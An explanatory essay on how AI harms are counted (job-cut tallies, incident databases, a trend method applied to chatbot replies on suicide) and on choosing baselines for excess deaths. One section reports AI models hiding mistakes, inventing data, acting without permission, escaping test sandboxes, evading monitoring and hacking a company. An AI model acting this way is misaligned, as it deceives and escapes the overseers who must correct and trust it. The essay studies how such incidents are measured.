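AI's share of announced job cuts has more than quadrupled, partly because cuts for other reasons halved. The largest reason for cuts in 2025 was DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, and most of those layoffs did not recur. Government cuts have fallen by 92% (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in the year before, the same 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would make up 12% of the total.

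The monthly number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much to measure what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* gives 142 for December 2025. The number was 1,265 in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. That rise is too sudden to reflect a change in AI's abilities, and more likely came from announcements by one or two large employers. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio's total rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, and Human Resources Director reports that the company gave AI as one of the reasons. The November count seems to include all the cuts in a plan that will take years to carry out and may change.

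It is also unclear how job cuts are counted when a company gives several reasons for them. *Human Resources Director* adds the cuts blamed on AI to those blamed on economic conditions and gets 61% of the month's total, which is valid only if each cut is counted under a single reason. If so, a layoff caused partly by automation but mostly by falling sales has to be counted under one or the other.

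Employers can have reason to exaggerate AI's part in job losses. "We are reorganising around AI" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people", so a company for which both are true could mention only AI. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, attributes job losses in technology to both AI and "over-hiring over the last decade".

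An employer worried about unions, customers or politicians can just as easily leave out AI and call the same decision "restructuring". That heading covered 133,611 cuts in 2025, more than twice as many as AI. A company that uses AI instead of hiring has no layoff to announce, so the count misses the effect on employment. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so nobody can say whether 142,393 is too high or too low.

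Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analysis firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that mass replacement of workers is not visible in the labour data. Payroll statistics don't rely on anyone's explanation of why jobs were lost, but they show only the net result of everything that happened in the economy. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and yet unemployment fell to 4%. Finding AI's part in the change in jobs requires an estimate of what employment would have been without AI.

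### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Economists try to avoid this circularity when estimating AI's effect on jobs by ranking occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or help with. Programmers would rank higher than roofers, for example. The ranking doesn't depend on why anyone lost a job, and the less exposed occupations serve as the baseline. If AI has had no effect, and nothing else has affected the two groups differently, employment in both should follow the same trend.

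Three studies from 2026 make this kind of comparison, and they partly disagree. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI.

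In the French case, the harm is that young people were not hired. No employer would announce that as a job cut, so Challenger's count could miss it completely even if every company reported its layoffs truthfully.

It is harder to establish whether AI caused the damage, mainly because interest rates rose at about the same time. Central banks in the United States and Europe began raising them in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but technology companies had also hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, so hiring of junior programmers might have collapsed around then even without chatbots. Roofers are a poor baseline for separating the two effects, because higher rates affect a building firm and a software start-up differently.

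Researchers can narrow the question by comparing occupations within the same company, where borrowing costs are the same, and by checking whether the gap began to open before late 2022. They can also look at older workers in the exposed jobs. If those workers kept their positions while beginners lost out, a general slump in the industry becomes a less convincing explanation, but it remains possible because companies short of money often stop recruiting beginners first. The Canadian result is evidence against blaming AI for the whole fall in youth hiring, at least in Canada. Together, the three studies make it plausible that AI has affected young people's entry into some occupations, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

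### Could the count have come out low?

One way to test whether a count is circular is to ask whether it would have been lower if AI had no effect. If AI had never helped with a ransomware attack, the eight groups would still have been on the list, and the answer would still have been 80.83%. If chatbots made no difference to anyone's risk of suicide, some of the people who died would still have used one, because many people do, and their families might still have sued. Columnists would then have written about the lawsuits, and the OECD's model would have labelled the columns.

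Challenger's count also fails, even though some of its monthly totals are low. The total was only 1,265 in October because few employers mentioned AI, and they could have mentioned it in 20,992 cuts the next month without replacing one worker with AI. Axis Intelligence's written rule for its tracker passes, since a judgment has to establish that AI produced the false citations before a case can be included. The tracker's entry for *State v. Smith* fails because it doesn't follow that rule.

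The labour-market studies pass this test because the gap between AI-exposed jobs and other jobs could have been zero, and Statistics Canada came fairly close to finding no gap. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because higher interest rates alone could produce a 19% gap and the test would not reveal that they were the cause.

Paeth and colleagues' case for publishing incidents before anyone has proved the cause still holds, because investigators can use an allegation to decide where to look. In *Prososki*, the wife's side said that AI had produced the husband's brief, his lawyer denied it, and the court declined to decide. If the later report is accurate, the accusation was correct, and a researcher who had seen it listed as an allegation in a tracker would have had good reason to go back and check.

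Employers' statements can be useful in the same way. Magrini advises companies to say in advance which problem AI is meant to solve and then compare the result with how things worked before. Procter & Gamble's announcement specifies a part of its workforce, a range and a date. An economist could track those product-supply jobs until 2030 and compare them with similar jobs at a manufacturer that has announced no such plan.

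## Does a rising number of incidents mean that AI is doing more harm?

Suppose every entry in an incident database described a real harm that an AI system had caused. A rising total still wouldn't show that AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of entries depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of recording

A hypothetical AI scribe listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. It occasionally adds an illness or a drug habit that the patient never mentioned.

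| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 1 million | 3 million | ×3 |
| Serious errors per million appointments | 200 | 100 | ×0.5 |
| Serious errors | 200 | 300 | ×1.5 |
| Share of errors that reach the database | 5% | 10% | ×2 |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 30 | ×3 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that scribe incidents had tripled, even though the number of errors rose by only half and the risk at any one appointment halved. Nobody could work this out from the incident counts of 10 and 30 alone, because the database would show the same counts if use and reporting had stayed the same and the scribe had become three times as dangerous.

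The formula also assumes that each harm produces at most one entry and that each entry records a real harm. Duplicates and mistaken attributions can raise the total even when the three factors stay the same.

### What the current totals show

In September 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's welcome page was number 1697, which is an identifier, not an exact total. Editors had just added a Kansas police lieutenant's arrest from 2022 and a knife attack in Zurich from 2024, so a chart of entries by date added would put both in 2026. Two of the five newest entries were about police officers who used the same number-plate reader to track partners or rivals, perhaps because somebody had gone looking for such cases.

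The OECD calls its collection a "media discourse monitor". It notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news is a sensible way to adjust for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure how much people use AI. For example, more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the incident share without reducing harm.

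The number of incidents counted also depends on which collections a study draws from. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Without the monitor, they would probably have counted far fewer incidents, even though the harm to children would have been the same.

According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026 of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, almost double the June figure. The monthly totals don't show whether AI systems behaved worse in July, people gave them riskier work, or people became more willing to report incidents.

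### From six incidents to tens of thousands

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six cases of misbehaviour by its models. The cases arose during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

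Ten days later the news site Axios published a far larger number. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources told Mills that these included escaping sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get round monitoring. The same day, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) contrasted the figure with the "dozens" of incidents that people had recently heard about from OpenAI.

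The number of incidents known to outsiders jumped in September, but the incidents themselves had happened over several months. The figure shows that the public record had missed nearly all of this behaviour. It doesn't show whether incidents are becoming more common, because nobody has published a comparable figure for an earlier period.

Much of the incident count is due to the number of times AI systems are run. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and deliberately provoke misbehaviour in some of them. In tests where escaping its sandbox was the only way to complete the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

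Most of the incidents have no known link to real-world harm. Marcus reasonably asks, "How about the others?", since the total doesn't show how many others there are or how serious they were. In a simple count, a failed attempt to get round a guardrail counts the same as the episode when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Mills's sources expect the total to grow as the investigations continue, which could happen even if the models are now behaving better.

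### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues have designed a method for judging trends when the data are this poor. An analyst starts with a precise monitoring question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe (SORT). For the scribe, the question could be how many of the patients whose appointments it writes up get a serious false entry in their records each year.

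The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank this evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

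The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure. Incident databases are mostly useful for setting a minimum for the harm estimate.

Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the trend in harm per exposure. Combining this with the trend in total harm gives four possible cases.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
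| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The hypothetical scribe would be classed as "mitigating", even though its serious errors rose by 100 from 2025 to 2026. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the categories don't show the absolute scale of harm, so readers also need the underlying estimates.

The method relies on biases staying stable, because it has no separate estimate of the probability that a harm is recorded. If a source records 5% of the harms in both years, each year's count is a twentieth of the true number, but the ratio between the two years is correct. The method works for a survey that asks the same questions every year, but it would fail for AI companies' security incidents in September 2026, when the chance that the public would hear of one had just changed enormously.

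### Four million bad conversations

Mengesha and colleagues' main example covers conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate how many times a year a chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025.

The incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024, both suicides, which gave a harm count of 2. The count for 2025 was 10,014 to 110,025, almost entirely because of two broader stories. One is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The other is a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures exposure, because it includes people in distress whether or not the chatbot answered them badly. Individual cases rose only from two to six in the AI Incident Database and from one to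 three in the OECD monitor.

For the main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025). They took the roughly 18% who live in the United States and scaled that number up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

They then multiplied the number of weekly users by 0.15%, the share whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024, 4 million over the whole of 2024, and 12 million over 2025.

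Finally, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied by the share of bad answers. From OpenAI's published evaluations, they estimated this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated the model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
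| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | ×0.56 |

Harm per exposure therefore fell to a little over half its earlier level (the paper gives 0.55), while exposure tripled. The result is "mitigating".

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from those ranges and classified each draw. By their formulas, about 82% of draws are mitigating and 14% are escalating. The method then moves some of this weight to "unclassifiable" because the draws don't all show the same direction of trend, which gives final weights of 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

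### Where the improvement comes from

This calculation multiplies exposure by the share of bad answers to get harm, so dividing harm by exposure just gives back the share of bad answers. The user numbers and the 0.15% barely affect the result, except that growth in users gives the later months of 2025 more weight. The improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, and the answer could have been "escalating" only if OpenAI had reported that its newer models were worse.

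For those evaluations, OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the chatbot failed 60% of the hardest cases, it may have failed a much smaller share of ordinary ones, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million could both be much too high.

The monitoring question and OpenAI's automated tests also define a bad answer differently. The tests flag answers that do not fully comply with OpenAI's desired behaviour. These could include a kind reply that discourages self-harm but leaves out a crisis line, which would not count as bad under the monitoring question. Even the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

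OpenAI's measures all show improvement, but by different amounts. On its automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of non-compliant answers fell from 23% for the August version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version. On a different benchmark for self-harm intent, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the same two models' scores imply a fall from 12.6% to 6.7%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimates that the rate of non-compliant answers fell by 65%.

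Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from October's model than from GPT-4o, the default for most of the period before August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues' drop from 60% to 8% is a larger reduction, of 87%. If the clinicians' figure is right, and August's model was somewhere between the other two, harm per conversation in 2025 was roughly 70% to 80% of its 2024 level. With the same allowances for error, more than half of the weight would then go to "unclassifiable". The choice between the two figures is therefore enough to change the verdict, and the clinicians' figure isn't necessarily better, because they also worked from a set of difficult conversations.

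Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that using ChatGPT to represent every chatbot could hide differences between products. Character.AI's answers could have stayed the same or become worse without affecting the estimate. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, and its chatbots, which play characters, are popular with teenagers. Most of the widely reported suicides in which people blame a chatbot involve teenagers.

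These figures are also counts of chatbot answers, not injuries. Someone who gets a terrible answer may close the app and ring a friend, and a person may die even after getting a good one. A fall in bad answers is welcome, but it can't establish that suicides fell, and four million bad answers do not mean four million injured people. Determining whether chatbots have contributed to deaths requires evidence about the people who died.

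The exercise is still useful because its assumptions are visible, so a critic can replace the 60% and see how the result changes. It also shows that better models may not be enough to reduce the total. If exposure tripled, the number of bad answers fell only if their share fell by more than two-thirds. Exposure may have grown even faster, since the calculation uses the same 0.15% for both years. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024.

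### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams have no verdict

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial companies. They used Verizon's annual reports, which draw on breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Between the years ending October 2024 and October 2025, recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the company was unknown in most of the sector's breaches, so the fall may be noise.

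No source separates breaches that involved AI from those that didn't. Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI, which turns a question about AI into one about cyberattacks in general. They don't estimate exposure, which is even harder to measure because it includes every failed or unnoticed attack.

The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 reported AI-assisted attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. According to its introduction, the counts show "what got noticed and written up", which may differ from what happened. Attackers may be using AI more often, but security companies may also be looking harder for signs of it. Only 57 of the tracker's 289 attacks since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

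FBI data provide some evidence of harm from investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices). Complaints of investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But the FBI's report had no section on AI before 2025, so there is no matching figure for 2024. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. The AI Incident Database's range for 2025, 23 to 970,166 victims, is too wide to be useful.

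Exposure would be the number of fake investment pitches that Americans came across, including the ones they ignored, and nobody counts those. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure is growing faster than the number of victims, which would make the scams "mitigating", but they leave the scams unclassified. This seems right, because people would soon repeat a reassuring label without mentioning that it was based on a guess. They think the government authorities that financial companies report breaches to may already have enough data to classify the cyberattacks. For the scams, researchers could ask a random sample of people how many fake pitches they have seen and whether they lost money, then repeat the survey a year later.

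## How is a baseline for excess deaths chosen, and how much depends on it?

The health-assistant example assumed that 90 people would have died of sepsis without the assistant. In practice, researchers have to estimate this number from other years, because they can't observe the same year without the assistant. Epidemiologists have the most practice at this, mainly from epidemics and natural disasters, and their estimates can differ widely even when everyone agrees on how many people actually died.

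### Counting deaths without judging each one

Excess mortality is the same subtraction as in that example, observed minus expected, applied to deaths from all causes. Dividing the excess by the expected number gives a percentage called the P-score, which makes it easier to compare places of different sizes. In a town with 100 expected deaths and 140 observed deaths, the excess is 40 and the P-score is 40%.

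Counting excess deaths is a centuries-old method, and it is attractive because nobody has to decide why any one person died. *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* (Rivera and Rolke, 2019) gives the example of someone who dies of a heart attack a week after a hurricane. The stress of the aftermath may have caused it, or it might have happened anyway, and often a doctor can't tell which. An analyst of excess deaths doesn't need to know, because if the storm caused extra fatal heart attacks, total deaths will be higher than expected whatever doctors wrote on the certificates.

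The same reasoning made excess deaths the preferred measure of COVID-19's toll, because countries differed in how much they tested and in when they certified COVID-19 as the cause of death. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts the worldwide excess for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, which is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported to the World Health Organization (WHO).

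This approach avoids circular attribution because nobody has to judge what caused each death, but it does require a judgement about how many deaths to expect.

### What goes into the expected number

An analyst first has to decide what to measure. A raw count of deaths goes up as a population grows. A crude death rate, the number of deaths per 100,000 people, adjusts for growth but still goes up as the population ages. An age-standardised rate also adjusts for ageing, because it is the death rate the population would have with a fixed mix of ages. The choice of measure can reverse the trend. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues, 2022) reports that before the pandemic, crude death rates in France and the United States were rising while age-standardised rates were falling.

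The next decision is which past years to use. Many COVID-19 studies used 2015 to 2019, but Europe had a severe flu epidemic in 2015, and including it raises the expected number of deaths and lowers the excess. Some researchers leave out the weeks affected by flu and heatwaves, and *A comprehensive analysis of all-cause and cause-specific excess deaths in 30 countries* describes an earlier study that did this. Excess deaths are then measured against a year without flu, although most real years have some.

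The baseline can be an average of those years, or a straight line or curve fitted to them and projected forwards. Analysts also have to allow for the seasons, because more people die in winter. They can compare each week with the same week in earlier years, or fit a smooth wave that peaks in winter. An error in the seasonal pattern matters less over a whole year than over a few weeks, when it could be mistaken for the effect of a storm.

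The length of the period studied also matters. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) reports 75 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Sweden in 2020 and 6 in Norway. In 2022 Sweden had 25 and Norway 88, and the totals from 2020 to 2022 were almost the same, at 117 and 121. Restrictions in Norway may have kept some frail people alive for another year or two, while some of those who died in Sweden in 2020 might not have lived until 2022 anyway. A study that ended in December 2020 would have led to a very different conclusion about the two countries' policies.

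### The same deaths against four baselines

In an invented country, the age-standardised death rate per 100,000 people was 1,045 in 2015, 1,010 in 2016, 1,005 in 2017, 980 in 2018 and 960 in 2019. It rose to 980 in 2020, when there was an epidemic.

| Baseline | Expected in 2020 | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015–2019 | 1,000 | −20 |
| Average of 2017–2019 | 982 | −2 |
| 2019 alone | 960 | +20 |
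| Straight line through 2015–2019 | 940 | +40 |

The epidemic year looks unusually healthy against the five-year average but clearly deadly against the straight line. The two baselines differ because mortality was falling before the epidemic. The average of 2015 to 2019 reflects mortality in about 2017, the middle of that period. The fitted line falls by 20 a year, so if mortality would have kept falling at that rate without the epidemic, the average is three years out of date and 3 × 20 = 60 too high. Using 2019 alone avoids most of this lag, but it relies on a single year that may have been unusually mild.

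Published estimates can differ just as much. In *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches*, Ceccarelli, Dorrucci and colleagues (2022) note that estimates for Italy's first wave of COVID-19, between February and May 2020, ranged from 25,700 to 51,000 excess deaths. When they ran three of the models on the same data for all of 2020, one came within 600 deaths of the official estimate and another was almost 16,000 above it.

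*Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* (Ferenci, 2023) tested the methods on simulated data, because the true baseline is unknown in real data. Ferenci repeatedly generated death records that resembled Germany's, fitted each method to the years up to 2019 and checked its predictions for 2020 to 2023. When mortality followed a steady trend, the average of past years had about 14 times the squared error of the straight line, even with the best choice of starting year for each. When mortality was flat, the average did slightly better than the line. When the trend changed direction, every method did badly.

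Ferenci also found that no method was best in every case and that the straight line depended heavily on its starting year. A line fitted to many years is stable but may reflect an outdated trend, while one fitted to only a few years is more current but follows random ups and downs.

### Which choices matter most?

Nepomuceno and colleagues calculated excess mortality in 2020 for 26 countries and regions under 16 scenarios. Each used crude or age-standardised rates, one of four baseline methods, one of three sets of reference years, and weekly or monthly data. The three baseline methods that included a trend gave similar results.

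The type of death rate and the method of calculating the baseline changed the estimates most. With age-standardised rates, a plain average gave a lower excess than the trend methods in every country. The gap ranged from 26 deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand to about 130 in Lithuania, where the average gave around a quarter of the excess that the trend methods did. Changing the reference years moved the estimates by up to 55 per 100,000, and switching between weekly and monthly data moved them by at most about 3.5.

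Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, tried all 66 runs of one or more consecutive years from 2009 to 2019 as the reference period. For each run, they averaged the death rates in five age bands, applied these averages to the population of 2020 and 2021, and compared the result with the actual deaths in 33 high-income countries. They also varied the length of the period under study from one to four years.

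| Country | Lowest excess, 2020–21 | Highest excess | Earlier fall in mortality (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4% | 18.7% | 3 |
| Germany | −4.3% | 4.6% | 7 |
| Slovakia | 0.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| South Korea | −24.7% | −1.2% | 23 |

The last column compares 2018–2019 with 2009–2010. American mortality barely changed over that decade, so the choice of baseline years makes little difference. In South Korea, mortality fell steeply, so a baseline from 2009 is far higher than one from 2019. A wide range therefore mostly indicates that mortality was already changing, not that the country keeps poor records.

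Germany may have had an excess or a deficit of deaths, depending on the years chosen for the baseline. The estimate changes between excess and deficit in 21 of the 33 countries, including Germany. Under every baseline, six of the other 12 had an excess and six had a deficit.

### Should mortality be expected to keep falling?

Levitt and colleagues conclude that estimates of the size of an excess are unreliable but that comparisons between countries are largely consistent across the analyses. The United States had the highest excess in 50 of the 66 analyses and never ranked lower than fourth. South Korea had the lowest excess in 59.

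Nepomuceno and colleagues found that most pairs of their scenarios ranked countries similarly, with correlations above 0.9, but some countries changed rank substantially. Adding a trend to the average moved Lithuania from eleventh to first and Slovakia from fifteenth to tenth. Italy moved to the top when they used crude rates, because it has one of the oldest populations in the world.

None of Levitt and colleagues' 66 baselines includes a trend, so they could not have seen the effect of adding one. Changing only the reference years moves the estimates for most countries in the same direction, so the countries' ranking changes little. But adding a trend raises estimated excess deaths a lot in countries where mortality had been falling fast and hardly at all where it had been flat.

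The main objection to baselines without a trend is that they give a country credit in 2020 for improvements it had made by 2019. South Korea's average deficit of 13.8% could mostly result from its earlier progress, while the United States gets almost no such credit because it had improved so little.

Levitt and colleagues reply that nobody can check whether the progress would have continued. Populations are ageing, medicine may be running out of easy gains, and countries with very long life expectancy have less room to improve. If a model assumes a steep fall in mortality, a country can have a good year and still show excess deaths because its mortality was higher than the model predicted.

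The case for including a trend seems stronger than the case against it when the baseline extends only one or two years ahead. Death rates had been falling for decades in most countries, and it would be odd to assume that the decline stopped in the very year the epidemic began. Ferenci's simulations support this, though partly because most of them had a smooth trend built in. Over five or ten years, Levitt and colleagues' objection is much harder to dismiss. Msemburi and colleagues add that ranking countries by single estimates is often misleading, since the uncertainty in a country's estimate can be larger than the gap between it and the next country's.

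### How Germany lost 73,000 excess deaths

In May 2022 the WHO published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany over 2020 and 2021. According to Ferenci, this was higher than every earlier estimate. The estimate from the World Mortality Dataset, which collects countries' death records, was 85,123.

Msemburi and colleagues, who produced the WHO's figures, traced the error to two steps whose effects compounded. The WHO scales up a country's death counts when it believes that some deaths went unregistered. It had done this to Germany's counts for 2016 to 2018, which made 2019 look like a sudden dip. The WHO then fitted a spline, a flexible curve that follows the data. The curve turned down towards 2019 and kept falling through 2020 and 2021, so the expected number of deaths was too low and the excess too high. With the original counts and a straight line, the estimate of excess deaths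 fell to 122,000. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, a sceptical analysis of German mortality, cites a figure of 101,505 from a later WHO dataset.

Critics blamed the spline for the error, but how much it contributed is disputed. Msemburi and colleagues report that the spline and the straight line gave similar results once they used the unadjusted counts. When Ferenci fitted a spline to unadjusted German data, it still turned downwards. However, Ferenci used weekly data instead of the WHO's monthly data, and had to guess how flexible the WHO's spline was because that setting had not been published. A stiffer spline performed well in the simulations. Plotting the WHO's spline before publication would probably have exposed the problem, since German deaths had been rising and the projection fell.

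The WHO's first estimate had a 95% interval of 161,000 to 229,000, which doesn't overlap with the revised interval of 101,000 to 143,000. Each interval reflected uncertainty within one model but not the possibility that the model was wrong, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the baseline is sound.

A model can also rule out some answers in advance. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, estimated excess deaths in countries without death records by modelling the logarithm of the excess. Only positive numbers have logarithms, so the model could not produce a deficit for any of those countries. Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022) raise this in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, where they compare IHME's method with their own for the WHO. IHME's reason was that few places had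 a deficit. That may be true, but the model's results for those countries are not evidence that deaths rose there.

### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. By December the official death toll was 64. The Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every death related to the disaster, so either the body had to be taken to San Juan or a medical examiner had to travel to the body. Deaths from interrupted treatment or a worsening chronic illness were easy to miss.

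For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died, rather than using death certificates. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) used the island's death records in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*. They projected the expected deaths for two different populations from the trend and seasonal pattern since 2010.

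| Method | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official certified count | To early December 2017 | 64 | |
| Household survey | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Survey, adjusted for people living alone | Same | 5,740 | 1,506–9,889 |
| Death records, census population | September 2017 to February 2018 | 1,191 | 836–1,544 |
| Death records, allowing for people who left | Same | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |

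The survey's interval is wide because the interviewers heard of only 38 deaths after the storm. Chance alone could easily move a count of 38 by about 12 in either direction. Each of those deaths stood for more than 300 across the island, so 12 deaths in the survey became almost 4,000 in the estimate. Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) answers the question of whether 4,645 people died by giving the interval and saying that 4,645 is in the middle of it. The conclusion of the survey paper is less careful. It says that the excess was more than 70 times the official count, although at the bottom of the interval it was 12 times.

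The last two rows of the table are based on the same deaths but different population estimates. Many people left Puerto Rico after the storm, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' census scenario ignored that departure, which raised the expected deaths by about 1,800 and lowered the excess from 2,975 to 1,191. They preferred 2,975, and a review cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* favours a similar figure, 3,000 to 3,500, after accounting for the people who left. Someone who saw only the 1,191 estimate and its fairly narrow interval would not know that 2,975 was possible.

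### When can an excess be blamed on something?

As a working rule, an analyst can attribute an excess to a suspected cause only if the excess is large compared with the spread of defensible baselines, and if nothing else that could explain it changed at the same time.

To apply the first condition, the analyst calculates the excess under each defensible baseline. The lowest result should be clearly above zero, and the gap between the lowest and highest is part of the uncertainty. The United States easily meets this condition, with a lowest estimate of 14.4% and a spread of 4.3 percentage points. Maria also meets it, because every estimate in the table is far above the official count, although the toll remains uncertain by a factor of two or more.

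Whether Germany shows an excess depends on which baselines count as defensible. The finding of an excess does not hold across all 66 of Levitt and colleagues' baselines, but those include 2009 on its own, which they agree is a poor guide to 2021. When they gave each year twice the weight of the one before it, Germany's average excess was 3.1%, and the WHO's successive estimates were all positive. Germany probably did have an excess, though nobody can state its size precisely. Analysts should choose their baselines before they see the results, since otherwise it is easy to find reasons to drop the inconvenient ones.

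The second condition is hard to meet. Hurricane Irma had damaged Puerto Rico two weeks before Maria, so Irma may have caused some of the September deaths. The island had also been losing population and had been in recession since 2006, according to Maryland Today's *Tracking Maria's Toll*. A slow decline can't explain a jump in deaths within weeks, but it makes the right baseline less certain.

In 2020 the virus, the lockdowns and the disruption of hospitals happened at the same time, so excess deaths reflect their combined effect. Several countries had fewer deaths than expected, which Msemburi and colleagues attribute partly to milder flu seasons and to pandemic measures that also reduced other infections. The WHO's totals also include deaths from unrelated crises, such as Armenia's war in 2020.

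Even a large and sudden excess does not show how people died. After the 2,975 estimate came out, GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months* reported that more research was needed to find out how the hurricane had been involved, and that the team hoped to interview the families. *A closer look at indirect causes of death after Hurricane Maria* used death records and found significant excesses for heart disease, diabetes, kidney failure, sepsis and several other causes, but none for cancer. That pattern fits an island where households went without electricity for an average of 84 days and many people could not get medicine. Kishore and colleagues' respondents blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted care.

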